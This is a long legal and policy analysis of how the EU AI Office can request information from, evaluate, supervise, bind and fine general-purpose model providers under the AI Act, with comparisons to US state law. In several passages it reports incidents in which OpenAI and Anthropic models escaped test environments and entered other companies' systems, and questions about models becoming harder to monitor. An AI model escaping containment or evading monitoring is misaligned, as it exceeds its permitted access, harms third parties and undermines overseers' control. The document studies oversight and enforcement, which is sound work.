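The AI Office sent its first requests for information under Article 91 about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, writing as a representative of model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's briefing gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

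One group of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies use cybersecurity and physical security to protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

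The other group concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Sources disagree about how many companies received the information requests. Euractiv and a Mondaq briefing report that more than 30 received the copyright questions alone. But *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who gave a total of more than 30 for both subjects. Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures roughly match the spokesman's total, so the safety questions probably went to about 10 companies. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were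 among the recipients.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is confusing. For AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, the Act distinguishes a simple request from a request by decision. A company may leave a simple request unanswered, but it risks a fine if its reply is incorrect or misleading. Mondaq's briefing makes no such distinction for model providers. Article 91 governs requests to them, and ignoring one can lead to a fine.

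Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which companies are legally obliged to answer but risk a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission sends the second request by choice, as a courtesy. In either case, a company that failed to answer could point to the title and argue that it thought the request was voluntary. The AI Office could avoid that argument by dropping the word "simple" from its letters to model providers.

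Nobody has had to test the point, because every company replied. Virkkunen said so in Lisbon on 9 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, and added that the AI Office was still analysing the answers, eleven weeks after sending the questions. On 6 November the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

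Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both done so. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, even an honest answer to an information request may be incomplete, and officials should ask what the company records about its agents before they ask what happened.

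In Lisbon, Virkkunen said formal investigations were a possible next step. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not opened proceedings against either company by early December.

The companies might also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its scope. A company that read the Act narrowly could refuse to answer questions about a model still in testing, and the Commission would have to defend its powers before seeing any evidence.

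### Insiders and business customers

Officials can ask for a document only if they suspect it exists. An employee who worked on the second round of tests in the example could tell them about it. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a model provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, they can stay anonymous while reporting in any EU language and answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

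The follow-up questions matter because an anonymous statement is weak proof. An official can use the inbox to ask for the date of the test and the name of the file, and then request that file from the company under Article 91. The company's own record becomes the evidence, and the whistleblower need never appear. (With a small test team the company might still guess who talked, so a sensible official would ask for a month's worth of files.)

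Article 89(2) provides a separate channel for "downstream providers", businesses that build their products on another company's model. They can complain that the model's developer has broken its duties, including those on risk evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A complainant has to explain why it qualifies, make a reasoned case and sign the form, so it can't stay anonymous. Some customers will hesitate to accuse a supplier their product depends on. But these customers use the model every day and may be the first outsiders to notice that its filters let through requests that the model report describes as blocked.

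The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. A watchdog such as the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, has no dedicated channel for such a complaint because it is neither an insider nor a downstream provider. It can still write to the office or go to the newspapers.

### Audits by outsiders

An auditor examines a company's records and procedures and reports whether it did what it promised. In the example, an auditor with access to the test logs would see both rounds at once if the contract covered every test on the model, not only those in the model report. An official who receives an audit should therefore read its scope first. The company often sets the scope, and it also chooses and pays the auditor.

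Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. California's SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe its use of outside parties, so a developer that makes very little use of them could apparently comply.

California has also legislated on outside checks in SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 started in 2025 as a bill to enrol AI auditors with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 started as a bill to let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. The original bills dealt with the quality of auditors and certifiers. Neither required a frontier developer to hire one, so unlike Illinois, they did not address whether a check takes place.

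In the EU, Virkkunen treats testing by external experts as a legal duty for the most capable models. She told TVN24 that the Commission had sent guidance on how to conduct such evaluations with its August requests. The guidance should make the results easier to compare. It also gives officials a benchmark, and they are likely to ask companies that depart from it to explain why.

An outside assessor's files can become evidence. The FTC's inquiry covers METR, the nonprofit evaluator that both OpenAI and Anthropic used to analyse incidents with their agents. Such evidence helps investigators, but companies may become more careful about what they show an assessor if they expect an authority to read it later.

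### Testing the model itself

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly. Christoph says it can do so either when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient or when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. Officials who want to test whether a company complies should therefore ask for information first and record exactly why the answers were insufficient. Otherwise the company could argue that they skipped a step.

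Before August 2026 the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly by then. In June, after months of requests, Anthropic agreed to share the model with the EU, according to The Next Web.

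The European Commission can now order access, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. Under Article 2, an access decision must specify the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available, the conditions, and a time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it handles at once).

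Throughput can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose the example model's true success rate is 26% and officials want to show that it exceeds the 20% threshold. They would need about 200 attempts for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to typically exceed 20%. At three hours per attempt, that takes 25 days if the attempts run one at a time, or 30 hours if they run twenty at a time.

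Article 2 lists several kinds of access that the Commission may demand. The right-hand column applies each of them to the example.

| Kind of access | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API), which customers' software also uses | Send 400 new harmful requests and count how many the filters block |
| Internal access, up to and beyond what employees have | Repeat the network test on a version without filters |
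| Source code | Check that the filters examine every request |
| Model weights | Retrain the model to stop it refusing, as a thief might |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | See whether the weights are in the more secure environment |
| The system's state during a session, to inspect or change it | Find out whether a failed attempt was due to the model or to a broken tool |

Employee-level access matters because the public version of a model can look weaker than it is. If it refuses to attack the simulated network, officials don't learn whether it could have succeeded. Staff often work with versions that refuse less. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an evaluation. A provider would probably break that rule if it let its automatic misuse detection suspend the officials' accounts halfway through a cyber test.

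Access must also be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot demand everything. It would struggle to justify taking a model's weights to check a filter that it could test through the API, but it has a good reason to ask for them if it wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model. A careful access decision would link each kind of access to a question that officials cannot answer without it.

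Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could record what officials do with the model, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. In the example, the filters' improved score proved little because the engineers had already seen the test requests. A company that could read the officials' tests would have the same advantage in the next evaluation, even without meaning to cheat. But companies also use logs to detect intruders, so disabling them weakens security. Officials could reduce the risk by specifying which logs to disable and for how long, and by keeping their own record, which the company can see afterwards if it disputes the findings.

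### Who may do the testing

The AI Office can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. Under Article 3 of the regulation, the Commission judges their independence by considering shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, previous appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any model provider over at least the preceding 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment.

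The Commission has to take these links into account, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. That flexibility is probably necessary. Christoph writes that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of those few learned the work by testing models for the companies. For instance, METR's analysis of incidents for OpenAI and Anthropic would count as relevant experience but also raise a question about its independence.

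Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert, but they have no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the expert's circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if a provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The regulation refers here to objections under paragraph 4 of Article 3, although providers' objections are in paragraph 5. A lawyer looking for an argument may notice.)

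Under Article 4, the Commission can find experts by publishing a call for expressions of interest and building a standing list from the replies, by appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly, or by using the EU's ordinary procurement rules. In an emergency, the panel and a standing list would save weeks.

The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make officials less dependent on the company's computers and staff. But if the Commission held a copy of the weights, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. For tests that need the weights, working on the company's premises may be safer, even if it gives the company a better idea of what officials are doing.

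### Officials who stay with the company

An evaluation covers one model at one time. Officials who rely on evaluations alone may miss a dangerous model that the company uses only internally, or the loss of half a test team's staff a month later. Wills argues for continuing oversight to close such gaps.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes letting supervisors read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels, even when they don't suspect a breach. They could then give informal advice, require changes or delay a release. Under the proposal, legislators would forbid companies from using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model unless they submit to this supervision. Supervisors could begin by spreading good practice between companies and would intervene more forcefully only if they found serious risks.

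Like Schuett and colleagues, Wills thinks it is too early for detailed rules, and he expects supervisors to adjust their demands as they learn. But in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind his essay, he argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, where the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work.

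Dedicated continuous supervision goes further. A team of officials works on one company for years and receives information all the time, not only at a release or an annual review. The officials need not work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, where much of the danger is physical, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

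One reason for such a team is that companies can prepare for a predictable inspection. A developer that knows officials will read its model report will make the report look good. This is harder when the same officials see the weekly test results, know which engineer ran the tests, and notice when a planned test disappears from the schedule. Another reason is speed, because a company can use a new model internally long before it publishes anything, and an official who starts with an information request will be weeks behind. The method is expensive, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

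Regulatory capture is the most serious objection. Officials who spend years with a company may come to share its view of what is reasonable, and some will hope to work there for several times their salary. Discretion makes this worse, because leniency can be mistaken for good judgement. Regulators elsewhere have tried to limit the problem by moving supervisors to a different institution after about five years, imposing a waiting period before they can join a company they supervised, and examining the same question at several companies at once. But rotating supervisors also removes their knowledge of the company, which was the reason for having a dedicated team.

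Comparing companies seems the most useful of these remedies for AI. If one team accepts a cyber threshold of 60% and another insists on 20%, their colleagues will see the difference, and somebody will have to explain it.

Accountability is harder to repair. Companies share secrets with supervisors because they expect confidentiality, so outsiders may never learn what officials knew before a disaster or why they did nothing. Wills accepts that broad discretion can conflict with the rule of law and lead to arbitrary decisions, and that companies may not know how to comply. His answer, careful institutional design and good hiring, is reasonable but incomplete, because a company that receives a hint by telephone rather than a binding decision has little to challenge in court. Giving written reasons for every serious request and having people outside the team regularly review its work would slow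 supervisors down somewhat, but would leave a record for a court or parliament to examine.

Wills also warns that supervisors could hold back useful innovations, that their remit could expand into unrelated problems, and that hackers could target the information they hold. He thinks governments can manage these risks, partly by limiting supervision to the most capable developers and the most serious dangers.

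The EU has part of this approach. The AI Office talks to companies regularly, can demand information and has wide discretion over what to do next. But a company does not need the office's permission to train or release a model, and according to Mondaq, the office has no power to interview a model provider's staff.

### How many people the work requires

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen said in a parliamentary answer that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Many of the others work on matters such as innovation policy.

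Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July the office's safety and compliance teams together had 72 people, and they do not work only on frontier developers.

Bank supervision gives a rough check on the estimate. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. If the EU did the same for the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions in August, it would need 150 to 200 people. The AI Office's safety team has about four people per company. A frontier developer has far fewer business lines than a large bank, so supervising it may take a smaller team. But four people would have trouble reading a framework in five business days while also analysing answers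 to an information request and preparing a model evaluation.

Outside experts can run some of the tests, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its evaluations. But officials still have to decide what to test and judge whether the company's explanation is sound. They also have more to supervise than when Pour Demain published its estimate, because the EU has since given the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that companies build on their own models.

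## Binding measures under the EU AI Act

If officials find a fault in a company's framework or model, the European Commission can make the company correct it in several ways. It can hold a structured dialogue and turn the company's offers into binding commitments. It can require specific measures under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can also open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and impose a fine under Article 101, which the company can challenge in the EU courts. The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in a fixed order, and it can require measures before it opens proceedings.

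EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the additions and deletions in a marked-up copy of the Act. An implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in the same month sets out the procedure for fines and the rules on access to models.

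To test these powers, suppose the developer with the 60% cyber threshold sells its model in the EU with the weak filters, as its own framework allows. Suppose also that the AI Office thinks the threshold is far too high and wants the developer to rewrite that part of the framework.

### What Article 93 covers

Under Article 93(1), the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure from a provider where this is necessary and appropriate:

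- Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 contains the duties of every model provider, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
- Point (b) covers measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level.
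- Point (c) covers restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to make the developer complete its technical documentation, but apparently not to make it lower its threshold.

If the Commission argued that the omission is a drafting slip, a court would probably side with the company. The Commission could point out that Article 88 gives it exclusive power to enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, and that EU courts prefer readings that give a provision practical effect. But Article 91, on information requests, refers to "Articles 53 and 55", so legislators evidently knew how to include Article 55 when they wanted to. Leaving it out of point (a) also makes sense, because officials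 can check fairly easily whether a company has a copyright policy, whereas Article 55 requires a judgement about danger, and point (b) makes them test the model before they act on that judgement.

The Omnibus did not close the gap. Osborne Clarke's copy shows no change to Article 93 or Article 101, although legislators added four new articles on the AI Office's powers over AI systems. The company could argue that legislators left Article 55 out a second time, but that argument is weaker because the Omnibus was mainly about other parts of the Act.

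### Can the Commission order a company to rewrite its framework?

Point (b) is the most direct route, but it starts with an evaluation, and the AI Office must consult the AI Board before carrying one out. The Act allows the office to investigate a systemic risk "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which suggests that it can also do so without one.

Suppose the office's testers find that the example model takes over the simulated network in 52 of 200 attempts, or 26%. They also send 400 harmful requests through the public interface, and 48 get past the filters. The Commission still has to explain why these results amount to a serious concern at EU level. It would need to show, for instance, how attackers could use the model against real networks, how many people could get hold of it, and how much harm those 48 answers could do. The company will reply that a simulated network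 has no security staff to notice the attack.

If the Commission wins that argument, it can require better filters or tighter access for this model, but it's less clear that it can require a new threshold for the next one. Point (b) doesn't expressly limit the mitigation measures to the model that the AI Office evaluated, so the Commission could argue that a 60% threshold will produce the same risk again. The developer could answer that nobody has evaluated the next model. If a court agreed, the developer could fix the filters, keep its framework, and release a successor under the old threshold. The AI Office would then have to start a new evaluation.

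The Commission may be unable to order a company to correct some faults. An evaluation of a model can hardly raise a concern about a missing internal audit function or a vague clause on who signs off a release, because those are faults in how the company manages risk. To act on them, the Commission would have to connect them to a danger it found in the model.

Oddly, point (c) contains the harshest measures but has no condition of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it would let the Commission restrict a model without evaluating it first. A court would still ask whether a milder measure would have worked, and taking a model off the market because of one paragraph in a framework would almost certainly fail that test. According to cash.ch's agency report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own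 system very dangerous should not put it on the market. To act on that opinion under point (c), the Commission would need evidence about the particular model and its safeguards.

The Commission can also fine a company for breaching Article 55 without first requesting any measure, because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions" in general. It could find that a 60% threshold left a systemic risk unmitigated and fine the company. A company that wants to avoid a second fine will then change the threshold, but Article 101 does not expressly empower the Commission to set the new one.

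Under each of these routes, the Commission addresses the risk itself and uses the framework only as evidence. A company that has not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, could therefore satisfy the Commission by improving its safeguards without changing its framework.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider under Article 93(2). If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to take mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour and avoid a formal finding that it broke the law.

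A commitment may be the best way to get a weak framework changed, because the company can promise things that the Commission would struggle to order. The developer in the example could offer to lower its threshold to 20% for all future models and to let an outside tester write the filter tests. The Commission would get a rule it can check, and the company would avoid a fine and a public dispute about whether its model is dangerous. The promise needs to be specific, because one such as "We will review our cyber threshold in the light of best practice" would be legally binding but still too vague for the Commission to check.

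Article 93 limits commitments to mitigating systemic risk at EU level, so a company can't use this procedure to settle a copyright case. It has no rule for offers that are too weak, but the Commission can presumably refuse them and then request a measure.

There is a more serious problem if the company breaks its promise. Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine:

1. infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
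2. failing to answer an information request, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
3. failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
4. failing to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The AI Act does not list breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. The Commission could argue that the commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, but the company would answer that it had offered the measure without being asked. EU competition law avoids this dispute by making breach of a commitment a separate ground for a fine.

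The implementing regulation provides a slower remedy. The Commission may reopen proceedings if the company breaks its commitments, if the Commission closed the proceedings based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. It must then prove the original infringement. The AI Office would be wise to finish its evaluation before accepting a commitment, even if the company offers one early to avoid the tests. If the company breaks the commitment a year later, the Commission will already have the evidence it needs to request the same measure under point (b).

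### How a request becomes enforceable

Measures that the Commission requests under Article 93 are enforceable, despite the word "request", because Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission then has to prove only that its request was valid and that the provider, at least through negligence, didn't carry out the measure. This is much easier than proving that a threshold left too much risk.

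The main dispute becomes whether the request is valid. Articles 91 and 92 list what a request for information or access must contain, including its legal basis and a deadline, but Article 93, which covers requests for measures, has no such list. Article 94 partly makes up for this by giving providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, the general law on product checks. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it takes effect. If the matter is too urgent, the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

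A developer can go to court before it is fined. EU courts look at an act's legal effects rather than its title, so a request that exposes the developer to a fine is probably open to challenge as soon as the developer receives it. The request still applies during the case unless the court suspends it. Without a suspension, the developer would have to improve its filters during the case or risk a fine if it lost.

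### The size of the fine

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
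| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

Article 101 sets this cap for all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that don't answer information requests or refuse access to a model, but the official text contains no such tier. He may have taken the figures from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion that hid a test result from the AI Office could be fined up to €60 million, compared with €20 million under Christoph's figures.

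Under Article 101, the maximum fine is higher relative to turnover for small companies. For AI systems, Article 99 limits small and medium-sized enterprises to the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could in theory face a €15 million fine, more than a third of its turnover. A fine of that size is unlikely because the Commission must take proportionality into account.

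For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' income. Christoph calculates that it would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. However, Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, so a group that keeps its AI developer in a separate subsidiary might argue that only the subsidiary's income counts. The cap is also based on the preceding financial year, so if a developer's turnover has since tripled, the maximum is only 1% of its current turnover.

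When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. Signing the Code might therefore lower a company's fine. But it could also hurt a company that ignores what it signed, because the Commission could use the signature to show that the company knew what good practice was and was at least negligent.

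### From opening to decision

The Commission can impose a fine only through formal proceedings, which it may open on its own initiative or after a complaint from a downstream provider. The AI Office can request information and evaluate models before proceedings open, so it may already have most of its evidence by then. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must give any downstream provider whose complaint started the proceedings a chance to comment, and then close them by a decision.

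Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply is limited to 50 pages in at least 12-point type, excluding annexes that serve purely as evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, but the company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

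Twenty-one days is short for a technical dispute. To repeat the AI Office's 200 attempts in that time, a frontier developer would have to run them in parallel, and it would also have to examine the results and write its reply. The Commission would be sensible to allow more than the minimum when the case depends on test results, because a judge may ask whether the company had a real chance to check them.

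The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, without redactions, and they may not pass on what they read. These advisers must not be employees of the company, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it. Neither the company nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

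This arrangement affects how the Commission can use comparisons between companies. Suppose the Commission argues that a company's 60% threshold is too high because three competitors use 20% to 30%. If the findings cite the competitors' unpublished frameworks, the company receives redacted copies. Its outside experts can read the full versions and may notice that the competitors used an easier simulated network, which would explain the lower thresholds. But they can't show the passage to the company's engineers, who know the test best. The experts have one week after gaining access to request a version they can share.

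The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it continued over time. Any investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten. The period is also suspended while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts, so companies have little to gain from delay.

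The Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on its own view of the right amount. This power covers only fines. In a challenge to a measure under Article 93, the Court can annul the measure but not rewrite it. If it found a required block rate of 99% excessive, for example, the Commission would have to set a new figure and give new reasons.

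### Interim measures before proceedings

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, but only before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, and its order can go as far as keeping a model off the market.

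The AI Act itself mentions no interim measures against model providers. The Commission based its implementing regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which authorise it to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An implementing act can add detail to a law but can't add essential new powers. A company whose model the Commission has blocked would argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The legislators did include the power to order interim measures in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

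The Commission can cite the 1980 *Camera Care* case as a precedent. The Court of Justice accepted there that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The court reasoned that the power to order a company to end an infringement would be of little use if the damage was done before the final decision. The Commission could make the same argument about its power to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93(1)(c).

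That argument is reasonable, but it relies on Article 93, which the implementing regulation doesn't cite as its basis. It also fits point (c) best, because an interim order to keep a model off the market would be a temporary version of a measure the Commission can already request. An interim order to lower a threshold would be harder to defend, as the Commission may have no power to order that permanently.

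Even a valid interim order has weak legal force, because ignoring one is not among the four grounds for a fine in Article 101. The Commission can't add this ground in an implementing regulation. To impose a fine, it would have to treat the order as a measure under Article 93 or prove the underlying infringement in full.

Article 93(1)(c) therefore looks like the safer choice in an emergency. The Commission can restrict a model under it, postpone the hearing because of the urgency, and rely on an express ground for a fine if the company refuses to comply. It could also cite the interim-measures rule as a second basis for the same decision. In any case, it would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

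### Stronger powers over AI systems

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is its main component. The table compares the two sets of powers.

| | Models | AI systems under the AI Office |
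|---|---|---|
| Inspection of premises | No express power | Yes, with a judge's authorisation where national law requires it |
| Order to end an infringement | Only through Article 93 | Part of the decision that finds the infringement |
| Binding commitments | Mitigation of systemic risk | Any relevant duty |
| Fine for breaking a commitment | Not listed | Up to 3% or €15 million |
| Fine for misleading information | Up to 3% or €15 million | Up to 1% or €7.5 million |
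| Periodic penalty payment | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Publication of decisions | No express duty | Required, with the company's name |

Apart from the fine for misleading information, the AI Office has clearer or stronger powers over the chatbot than over the model inside it. The biggest practical difference is the periodic penalty payment. For a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, 5% of average daily turnover is about €274,000 a day. The total would match the maximum fine for most infringements after 219 days and keep growing. A model provider that ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3% of turnover, after which the Commission would have to start again with new preliminary findings, so a company that earns more from the model than the fine might decide to pay it.

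Article 101 does not give the Commission power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. It mentions "the fine or periodic penalty payment" only in describing how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on time limits. The phrase in Article 101 may be left over from an earlier draft. Legislators spelled out the power in detail for AI systems, so a court is unlikely to infer it for models from a passing mention.

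Officials may be able to reuse evidence across investigations of AI systems and AI models. The AI Office may use what it collects about a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes also cover the duties of model providers. If inspectors checking a chatbot found the log of a hidden cyber test, they could probably use it in a case about the model. But they could not inspect the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model. The office must tell the company the subject and purpose of an inspection, and a national judge who has to authorise it can ask why the office suspects an infringement.

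Officials also have few reasons to inspect yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The rules that already apply are mainly transparency duties and bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that a ban on systems that produce sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. An inspection under that ban would be unlikely to lead officials to examine a company's cyber threshold.

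The detailed procedure for AI systems was still a draft in the autumn. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the draft largely follows the rules for models, with a ten-year limit on fines and file access through outside advisers. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft but asked for more protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

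### Formal steps by December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent requests for information but, as far as is publicly known, had taken no further formal step against a model provider, such as an evaluation under Article 92, a measure or binding commitment under Article 93, an interim measure, the opening of proceedings or a fine.

A request for information does not open proceedings or establish fault, and Virkkunen told ECO in November that such requests are always the first step. In October, however, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that Virkkunen had confirmed at a summit in Dublin that there was an investigation, but the step it described was a request for information.

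The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to go further. Their open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), called for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and for the capacity to verify what companies declare about themselves. Uuk also reported that the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers could give the AI Office a reason to evaluate a model, especially if they are insufficient.

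The incidents themselves may be a poor basis for a first binding measure. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But the Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose agents escape has not supplied them to anyone. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, though it uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems. A court might accept the official's reading in light of the Act's purpose, but the reading fits the wording poorly.

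The Commission would have a stronger case for acting against a model that the company already sells in the EU, if the incident revealed a weakness that the two models share. It would still have to check when that model was placed on the market. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so until then a measure against such a model based on Article 55 would be premature.

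Four months without proceedings is not unusually slow. The Digital Services Act's main duties for large platforms applied from August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Later stages can take much longer. On 3 December 2026 the Commission sent Meta preliminary findings about scam advertisements in an investigation launched in 2024, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*. Meta rejected the findings and can still contest them before any fine. If a case about a frontier model took as long, the company could replace the model several times before the Commission decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

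## Penalties and court orders in the United States

In the EU, the Commission can itself rule against an AI company, which must then go to court to overturn the decision. In the United States, the government usually has to go to court first. A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, investigates the company and then asks a judge to impose a penalty or order a change. The company can carry on as before until the judge agrees or it settles.

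American judges can, however, order changes that the Commission may be unable to require. The scope of those orders depends on which law the attorney general uses.

### What California can penalise under SB 53

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty under SB 53 if it does any of four things:

1. fails to publish or send a document that the statute requires, such as its framework or a summary of the risks from internal use;
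2. makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework;
3. fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
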